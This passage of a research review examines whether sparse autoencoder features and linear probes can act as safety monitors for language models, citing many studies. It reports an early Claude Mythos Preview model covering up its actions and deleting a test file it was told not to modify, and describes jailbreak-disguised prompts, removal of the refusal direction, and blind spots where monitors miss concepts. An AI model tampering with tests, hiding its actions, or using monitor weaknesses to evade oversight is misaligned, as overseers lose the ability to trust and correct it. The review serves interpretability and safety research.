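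The team did all of this on early versions of Mythos Preview, and says it hasn't seen the cover-ups in the final version. Anthropic says it also used SAE features to investigate Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why a feature might stay silent

When a deception feature doesn't fire on a lie, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The label is wrong or too broad. The feature may stand for betrayal in fiction, say, while a feature with an unrelated label tracks the model's lies.
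- The SAE is reading the wrong layer, or the researchers are looking at the wrong token. The decision to lie may be visible before the first word of the reply and gone by the end.
- The dictionary has no feature for this kind of lie, or the information is spread over many features. Feature absorption could also silence a general deception feature.
- The model doesn't represent what it is doing as deception. It may be playing a role or continuing a familiar pattern of text.

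There is some evidence for the middle two. Anthropic looked for signs that its models were aware of being tested at the colon just before a reply, because the models often store information about the coming reply there. Averaging over a whole conversation would dilute a signal at one such token.

In another case from Mythos Preview, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, and a feature for knowingly breaking rules fired. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions mentioned someone grading the work, but no SAE feature for this fired. Anthropic suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one. This is plausible, but the verbaliser may have invented the grader, since verbalisers can make up details and the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests.

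One change to the game in *The Secret Agenda* could separate the four explanations. Every liar in the current game is a Slug who claims to be a Snail, so a feature could single out the lies by combining the speaker's role with the words of the claim. The new game would add honest players of both kinds and a version of the rules in which Snails gain by posing as Slugs. If r is 1 for a Slug and −1 for a Snail, and c is 1 for a claim to be a Slug and −1 for a claim to be a Snail, then a speech is a lie when r and c differ.

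Suppose that the activations contain only one direction for the role and one for the claim. Any linear score then has the form

$$s = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma$$

The scores of the two kinds of lie add up to 2γ, and so do the scores of the two kinds of honest speech, so no threshold can put both kinds of lie above both kinds of honest speech. If a single feature or a linear probe separates them in new games, the activations must contain something more, such as a direction for the mismatch between role and claim. Under the original rules, a feature with strength ReLU(r − c − 1) would fire on every lie and on no honest speech, without representing lying in general.

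The next step would be to train a probe at each layer, at several token positions, and compare it with the SAE's features:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A feature with another label fires on both kinds of lie and on neither kind of honest speech |
| Wrong layer or token | A deception feature separates lies from honest speeches at another layer or position |
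| Missing feature | The probe works on the activations but not on the SAE's reconstruction of them |
| Information spread over many features | The probe works on the reconstruction, but no single feature does |
| No representation of deception | The probe fails at every layer and position, although the model can state its role correctly |

Researchers would have to choose any promising feature on one set of games and test it on another. They could also adapt the check that Ma and colleagues used on reasoning features by inserting words such as "secret" into honest speeches.

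The explanation in the last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because a probe can also fail for lack of data or because no single direction captures how the model represents lying. If that explanation is true of some lies, a better dictionary won't help with them. A monitor would instead have to read what the model represents as true, in this case its role, and compare that with the model's output.

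## How well do classifiers built on these features hold up on unfamiliar data?

SAE features that are unreliable individually may still work well when a classifier combines many of them. Researchers can compare such a classifier directly with a linear probe, because both can be trained on the same labelled examples and tested on the same data. If SAE features match the concepts that a model uses, the classifier should perform better than the probe on data unlike the training examples.

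### How the comparison works

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Record the model's activations on two groups of labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and run the SAE on them.
2. Choose the k features that best distinguish the two groups.
3. Train a linear classifier on the strengths of those features, and a linear probe on the raw activations.
4. Test both on new examples from the same source, then on examples that differ in source, language, style or format.

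A common way to choose features in the second step is to rank them by the gap between their average strengths in the two groups, which contain n₁ and n₀ examples:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x \in \text{positive}} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x \in \text{negative}} f_i(x)\,\right|$$

The usual measure is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

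A probe can use any direction in activation space, so it can pick up accidental cues, such as a difference in punctuation between the two groups. A classifier with only five SAE features can pick up fewer such cues, and a person can read the features' labels and remove any features that look irrelevant. That was the main reason to expect SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data.

But punctuation may have its own feature, and the ranking will then select it as readily as a feature for harm. A classifier built on features also can't use the part of each activation that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out, whereas a probe can.

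Both methods need labelled examples, so these experiments test whether SAE features are good inputs for a detector. Templeton and colleagues' hope that the features could catch dangers nobody has examples of remains untested here.

### Changes of language and format

The first results slightly favoured SAEs. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic described preliminary experiments in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests related to biological weapons, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the classifier built on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one built on raw activations. The gap was larger than on the same prompts before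 translation.

However, raw activations did slightly better on a dataset called "human". If people wrote those prompts, as the name suggests, this was the test most like real use. The SAE was also unusually well suited to the topic, because the team had oversampled biology in its training data. The SAE that scored 0.96 was trained on a mix that was 90% biology.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE classifiers. Adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on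 average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

The two lead authors had published a more favourable post a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative".

Eight of the tasks had unfamiliar test data. Three of these test sets changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Linear probes generally did better than SAE classifiers on the unfamiliar data.

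One language task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was more active on the English version than on any of the others, and didn't activate at all on the French one. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, in contrast, activated on sentences about the bridge in every language its team tried. We can't tell from a label whether a feature detects an English phrase or its meaning, because both kinds of feature get the same label if all their strongest examples are in English.

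### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained classifiers to tell whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. The training data combined harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The unfamiliar data came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that look toxic.

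The team also disguised some of the prompts. They added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to comply) to harmful requests, and paired some harmful texts with innocent requests, such as counting the words. The unfamiliar set used different disguises from the training set, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by memorising the ones it was trained on.

A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it and also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

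To find out whether the SAE was losing relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

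With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts from familiar sources. The reconstruction probably kept enough cues to separate harmful from harmless prompts from familiar sources, but some of those cues stopped working on unfamiliar ones. A team that tested its SAE only on familiar data would have missed almost all of this loss.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, or it may represent accidental cues just as well as real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that SAEs miss concepts. In its tests on artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only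 9% of those features.

The DeepMind team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being. The probing results alone wouldn't have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team still expected SAEs to help people explore puzzling behaviour in models, and Google has since continued its SAE work, releasing Gemma Scope 2. For monitoring, though, probes have become a serious option. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as active safety monitors and lists SAEs as one of several ways to refine them.

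More recent work supports the finding that linear probes can detect harmful requests, but it also shows that a classifier with an AUC near 1 can still miss most of them when few false alarms are allowed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models. The direction works on three datasets not used in training, and about 100 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were enough to find it. The paper also describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

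*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a stricter test with 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording. A harmful request could score higher than its partner but lower than harmless requests in other pairs, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocked more harmless ones. Even if probes clearly outperform SAE classifiers, they may be too inaccurate to decide by themselves which requests to refuse.

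### Good features that the search doesn't find

An SAE might contain features that work on unfamiliar data even if the standard search picks others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found this for answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They chose this concept because it takes very different forms. If a prompt gives values for n and u and asks for n × t, the question is unanswerable because t has no value. If a prompt mentions a person and asks for their age, whether the question is answerable depends on whether the model has information about that person.

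The team used Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 features. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, to search for single features that predicted whether a question was answerable. They then tested the best ones on four other datasets. Within SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

Results on the other datasets were uneven. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few of the top features matched the probe on IDK, another set of passages and questions, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make performance on the other datasets considerably worse, probably because BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question.

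At layer 20, the features chosen on SQuAD did worse overall. The same SAE had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD didn't select them. Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the new datasets. Some of the good features at layer 20 may have done well by chance, but even if none did, someone monitoring for a new danger would have no labelled examples to find them with.

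Choosing features by their labels doesn't solve the problem either. Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight leading features for each of three tasks on which SAE classifiers had generalised badly, asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by how relevant their labels were, and kept only the best-ranked ones. In the "living room" task, the lowest-ranked feature was for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 for that task and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the change of data, and even the highly relevant "living room" feature failed in French, so irrelevant features weren't the main problem.

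Labels were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated their two groups, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. Removing it lowered scores on several of their synthetic datasets, because the test sets had the same accidental pattern, but made no difference on the "human" one.

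Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults but showed that a probe could reveal them too. When they ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The AI-written examples in its training data ended in a full stop more often than the human-written ones.

SAE features did have one advantage, since errors in the labels can't change what a feature responds to. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the majority vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Across all sentences, the feature was about as accurate as the probe.

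### Sketches, paintings and an unseen fish

SAEs trained on image models give similarly mixed results. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on the final embeddings that three vision models produced for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained one linear classifier on the SAE features and another on the original embeddings, then tested both on four sets of unfamiliar images with ImageNet labels. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with the average in the last row calculated from their figures:

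| Test images | DINOv2 | With SAE | CLIP | With SAE | ResNet | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Average | 67.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 29.4 |

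In the table, SAE features did better than the original embeddings in five of 12 comparisons, and their average was lower for all three models. The largest change was a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features generalise better, which is a broader claim than these results support. They also say that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original embeddings.

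The gains on DINOv2 may still be real. The SAE gave the classifier eight times as many inputs as the embedding did, which could have helped by itself. But SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to those for the original embeddings, which suggests that sparsity produced the gains, not the extra inputs.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in favour of the original embeddings. The experiment used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and embeddings from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. The SAE classifier assigned an image to a class only if every feature in a chosen set fired. Its best F1 scores were 0.897 with TopK SAEs and 0.752 with ReLU SAEs, compared with 0.998 for a linear classifier on the embeddings.

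This comparison is uneven because the linear classifier learned its direction from the labels and was scored on its training images, whereas the SAE method used labels only to choose among existing features. So the result shows that the embeddings contained information these combinations of features didn't capture, but it doesn't measure how well either method generalises.

In a more direct test of unfamiliar data from the same study, the team removed all images of tench, a freshwater fish, from the SAEs' training data and then tried to detect tench with features learned from the other nine classes. With a TopK SAE, a single feature had an F1 score of 0.98 when training included tench, but the best combination of features reached only 0.80 when it didn't. With a ReLU SAE, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of 61%, so it missed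 about four in ten tench images.

An SAE can therefore partly detect a concept that was absent from its training data. But tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, so results might be worse for other classes. The team also had to use labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each team combined information across tokens. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, which records whether the feature fired anywhere. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken's team did the same with each number in the raw activations. This works badly because those numbers have no meaning on their own. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 3), which may represent something that neither token does.

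Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this mattered on 60 of their datasets. When both methods used only the last token, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifiers could use maxima over all tokens but the probes couldn't, they won on 19.6%. The team then gave the probes a better way to combine tokens, with one learned direction q to weight each token's activation x_t and another, v, to score it:

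$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

With these probes in the comparison, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues also reported an advantage for SAE classifiers on text, but compared them only with single-token probes. Smith and colleagues found that taking maxima helped little in their experiment, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harm at the token that ends the user's message.

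The SAEs also differed in how well their training data fitted the task. Bricken and colleagues oversampled biology data, and Smith and colleagues got better results after training their SAE on conversations. Kantamneni and colleagues and Heindrich and colleagues used public SAEs unchanged. Closely matched training data probably explains some of Anthropic's better results, but it also makes those results less relevant to a danger that nobody has thought to include in the training data. Newer SAE designs have not clearly helped. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

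The two results on translation can both be right. Kantamneni's team traced its failure in French to one feature for an English phrase. Bricken's classifier could use many features for a broad topic, and some may respond to meaning in any language. It also had more room to outperform classifiers on raw activations, which scored 0.90 on Anthropic's translated prompts and 0.999 on DeepMind's unfamiliar ones.

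Probes also have weaknesses, as Heindrich and colleagues found with questions about celebrities. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can happen to a probe. Suppose three concepts have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.8, 0.6), and we want to detect A. In the training data, A always appears with B, giving (1.6, 0.8), and the examples without A contain B and C, giving (−0.2, 1.4). A probe whose boundary is the line midway between these two points separates them. In the new data, A appears with C, giving (0.2, 0.6), which is on the wrong side of the boundary, so the probe misses A. The probe's threshold is too high for examples without B because B overlaps with A and was present in every training example.

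This problem arises because the space has fewer dimensions than there are concepts. If it had at least as many, and no concept's direction were a linear combination of the others, a probe could respond to A and ignore both B and C. Language models are thought to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so a probe that is nearly perfect under one shift in the data may fail under another.

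*Stop Probing, Start Coding* proposes sparse coding, which searches for the best few features for each activation separately instead of using an encoder to calculate their strengths in a single step. In a small artificial example with three concepts, the training data contained two of the three possible pairs. Sparse coding recovered the concepts in the missing pair, while SAEs failed even when they were trained with the correct strengths.

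## Which safety-relevant concepts would a text-trained dictionary miss?

A feature can't carry over to images, or from discussion to instances, if the SAE never learned it. Whether an SAE learns a feature for a concept depends largely on the size of its dictionary and on how often the concept appears in its training text.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had features in their SAEs. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. By this check, the largest SAE had features for about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet could name individual streets in many of the boroughs.

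The true share may be a little higher, because a borough's feature could fire without ranking in the top five. The SAE also covers only the middle layer, and Sonnet may retrieve some facts about London in other layers.

To find out why some concepts had features and others didn't, the team took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live (not dead) features:

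| SAE | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million features | About 1 million | About one mention in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million features | About 2.7 million | About one in 2.7 million |
| 34 million features | About 12 million | About one in 12 million |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest one had. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute needed depends on the product of the two. On those assumptions, the larger SAE would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute to train.

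The rule is based on things with one-word names, and even there the counts contain errors, since "lead" is both an element and a verb. It suggests that the dictionary would cover broad dangers, because words like "deception" and "malware" surely appear more than once in 12 million tokens. The dictionary is more likely to miss specific dangers, such as a little-known toxin or a new way of breaking into a program.

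But the rule is based on how often a concept's name appears. A high count for "bribery" doesn't show how often the text contains an actual bribe, so we can't use it to determine whether the SAE has a feature that fires on bribes.

A dictionary with no feature for a concept may still capture it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A monitor could watch for both at once, though the pair might also fit Buffalo. Someone would also have to know the combination in advance, which rules out this approach for dangers nobody has foreseen.

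### The text matters more than the model

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determined what the SAEs learned. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by training SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with different text. One SAE learned from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

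The team tested the SAEs on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests. A good SAE should rebuild the direction from a few relevant features.

The SAE trained on conversations matched the direction far better. One of its features matched it at least as closely as 32 features from the Pile SAE did. The conversation SAE's leading feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's leading features included one for the ends of the assistant's replies and one for line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

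The Pile SAE did have a feature related to harm, which fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. This looks like the difference between discussion and instances, since the Pile SAE learned a feature for the topic of harm, while the SAE trained on people's requests learned one for harmful requests.

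Next, the team trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, before chat training. An SAE trained on conversations using the base model's activations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model's activations. The SAE's training text therefore mattered more than whether the model had already learned to refuse. The results come from one very small model with one SAE per condition, and a much wider Pile SAE might have learned the missing feature.

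An SAE trained on a base model usually works well on the chat model. In an earlier post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), the same team found this for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, except on fewer than 1% of tokens, whose activation vectors were unusually long. Training the SAE further on 5 million tokens fixed those exceptions, compared with 800 million tokens to train one from scratch. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that transfer depends on the model and its finetuning.

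More recent measurements support the view that a change of text matters more than a change of model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models using general text. Switching from general text to conversations raised the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

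The loss for refusal was much larger than those small losses suggested. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. The best combination of 64 features reached 0.51, which means it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

However, the model's refusals depended mostly on that quarter. When Galichin and colleagues removed the 64-feature combination from the chat model's activations, the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, a drop similar to the one from removing the full direction. So the dictionary contained the relevant information, but it was spread over dozens of features, and the team needed labelled harmful and harmless prompts to find them.

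Chat training also changed when the features fired. Of the 64 features most associated with harmful instructions in the chat model, only five were among the top 64 in the base model. A label written from the base model's activations may therefore be inaccurate for the chat model, even if the SAE still reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

### Training a dictionary for one subject

Developers who know which rare subject they care about can specialise an SAE in that subject instead of training one with a billion features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small sample of text on the subject, search the model's training data for similar text, and continue training a general SAE on the results. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. The specialised SAE had features associated with more of the rare physics words than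 an SAE that had continued training on general text.

The method used to search for training text affected how well the SAE worked on unfamiliar material. Searching by shared keywords worked reasonably well for physics papers similar to the original sample but much worse for physics instructions in another format. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the SAE learned the layout of the papers.

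Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare cases would count for more. If L_i is the SAE's loss on example i, training normally minimises the average over N examples. The tilted version minimises

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

A larger t gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.4, but the tilted loss is 2.85 with t = 1 and 4.77 with t = 10, close to the loss on the worst example. Muhamed and colleagues report that this weighting improves detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduces precision. That trade-off may suit a safety monitor, although garbled text can also have a high loss, and the SAE could waste features on it.

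Another option is to train the SAE on a single subject from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of the gain may come from the data's uniform format, since about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples were multiple-choice questions from one collection. The SAEs also left some of the variance unexplained, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a subject needs.

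A cheaper method keeps the general SAE and adds a small one to correct its errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an extra SAE with 1,024 features on whatever the general SAE had failed to rebuild. If x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, the extra SAE learns to output ê ≈ x − x̂, and the combined reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The table shows the percentage of variance explained, for SAEs on a Qwen model and a Llama model:

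| Text | Qwen, general SAE | Qwen, with extra SAE | Llama, general SAE | Llama, with extra SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9 | 71.7 to 71.9 | 67.2 | 67.1 to 67.6 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |

The extra SAEs helped on all three subjects and barely changed the results on general text. Training the general Qwen SAE further on UN debates raised its score on the debates to 85.0% but cut its score on general text to 51.5%.

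A developer worried about biological weapons or hacking could use any of these methods today. The methods are of little use against a danger nobody has identified, because someone has to choose the subject and have text about it.

### What larger dictionaries still leave out

Larger dictionaries may not capture everything either. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of activations that SAEs fail to rebuild in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict this error from the activation with a single matrix B, which splits the activation into three parts:

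$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + Bx + r$$

Bx is the part of the error that the matrix predicts, and r is the remainder. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, which suggests that the SAEs were missing whole groups of directions. In the middle layers studied in most detail, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had a smaller Bx but about the same r.

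If that trend continues, adding features will never remove r. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger SAE would learn are mostly in the predictable part. When they trained new SAEs directly on r, the resulting features were harder to interpret. But removing r still worsened the model's predictions about as much as r's size would suggest.

Nobody knows whether r contains anything relevant to safety. It may include concepts that don't correspond to single directions, as well as errors from the SAE's encoder. A linear probe at least has access to r, although it may not be able to extract a concept from it.

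### Things people see but seldom describe

A text-trained dictionary can miss concepts that are common in pictures but rare in text. Suppose a hand gesture appears in one photograph in 1,000, but people mention it only once in 100 million tokens. They would have to mention it about eight times as often for Anthropic's largest SAE to have an even chance of containing a feature for it. The gesture's frequency in photographs doesn't improve those odds, because the SAE wasn't trained on photographs.

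This matters most if the language model was also trained on images. The model may then have learned the gesture well and could act on it, while a monitor using the text-trained dictionary would have no feature for it.

A text-trained dictionary might miss a new variant of an extremist symbol, the look of a forged stamp, or a particular arrangement of laboratory equipment. Combinations of text features could cover some of these. For example, features for glassware, tubing and heating could together represent the laboratory equipment. Text features are less likely to cover tiny changes to an image's pixels that make a model misread it, because such changes are hard to describe in words.

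There is little evidence on visual concepts that text rarely mentions. A search found no study that checks whether a text-trained SAE has features for them. The features that Anthropic followed from prose into drawings were for things with common names, such as eyes and mouths. The SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained on a vision-language model had many features for colours, shapes and patterns, but most colours and shapes also have names. VISTA wouldn't add any missing features, because it trains the projector to express pictures through features that the text dictionary already has.

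### Can a poor reconstruction serve as a warning?

An SAE that lacks a concept should reconstruct activations containing it less well, so a high reconstruction error might indicate that an input contains concepts the dictionary lacks. This works for some large changes in input. For example, the Qwen SAE's explained variance fell from 71.9% on general text to 45.5% on Russian.

Explained variance works much less well for detecting a single missing concept. Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE explained 75.4% of the variance on conversations, compared with 81.2% for an SAE trained on them. The gap was only about six points, but the Pile SAE had no good feature for harmful requests. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment, general SAEs did almost as well on UN debates as on general text, but they had missed enough that adding 1,024 new features raised their score by eight or nine points.

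Reconstruction error is a weak signal that a dictionary lacks a concept. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have a squared length of 100, and the SAE leaves 25 of this unexplained on average, with a standard deviation of 6 across tokens. If a dangerous concept with no feature adds 4 to the error, that is only two thirds of a standard deviation, so many ordinary tokens would have a higher error than a token with the dangerous concept.

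Engels and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error from the activation, which suggests a better alarm. A monitor could subtract the predicted error and track only the remainder. If the probe explained 90% of the variation, the standard deviation in the example would fall from 6 to about 1.9, and the extra 4 would be about two standard deviations above normal. This assumes that the missing concept doesn't also change the prediction, and nobody seems to have tested such an alarm.

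Even then, the alarm would miss a concept that the SAE rebuilt from unrelated features, because the reconstruction error would be low even though the feature labels were wrong. With a text-trained SAE in an early layer, nearly every picture would also set off the alarm, so the monitor would need a baseline error from ordinary pictures to detect unusually high error.

Another approach is to ignore the error and check whether the pattern of active features is unusual. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained SAEs on several layers of each classifier and calculated the average feature strengths for each class. For a new image, they compared its feature strengths z at layer l with the average μ for the class that the classifier predicted:

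$$s_l = \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_l}{\lVert z_l \rVert\, \lVert \mu_l \rVert}$$

The method averaged this score over the layers and treated images with low scores as unfamiliar. On a vision transformer, it had an average AUC of 0.924 across eight sets of images from outside the classifier's categories, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it was only slightly ahead of the best alternative (0.896 against 0.893).

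Results varied widely between the sets behind these averages. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the vision transformer version wrongly accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of images in SSB-Hard, the hardest set. An unfamiliar danger that resembles ordinary content could easily go undetected.

Karmacharya and colleagues used SAEs trained on images, and their score requires a predicted class for comparison. A language model has no such classes, so a monitor would need a substitute, such as groups of typical conversations. This kind of score also flags all kinds of unfamiliar input, most of which will be harmless.

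### Is discussion in the training text enough?

Anthropic's hope was that an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger would also catch specific instances. For this to work, several things must be true of the same concept:

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model represents the danger when it occurs, at a layer the SAE reads | Good for harmful requests, which linear probes detect well. Unclear for lies and other misconduct by the model |
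| The training text mentions the concept often enough for the size of the dictionary | Likely for broad concepts such as deception, unlikely for rare or new techniques |
| The model uses the same direction for discussion and for instances | Supported by examples such as flawed code and eyes in drawings, but not tested across many concepts |
| The SAE learns that direction and not just the vocabulary of the discussion | Doubtful. The Pile SAE learned "referring to harm", and many "reasoning" features respond to stock phrases |
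| More specific features don't take over on the instances | Often false for first letters because of feature absorption. Not tested for dangers |
| Someone can choose the feature before seeing an instance | Mixed. Some features flagged misconduct in Claude Mythos Preview, but most of the chosen deception features stayed silent on lies in a game |
| For images, the visual tokens fit the dictionary | Supported in the later layers of Gemma 2, but not in every model |

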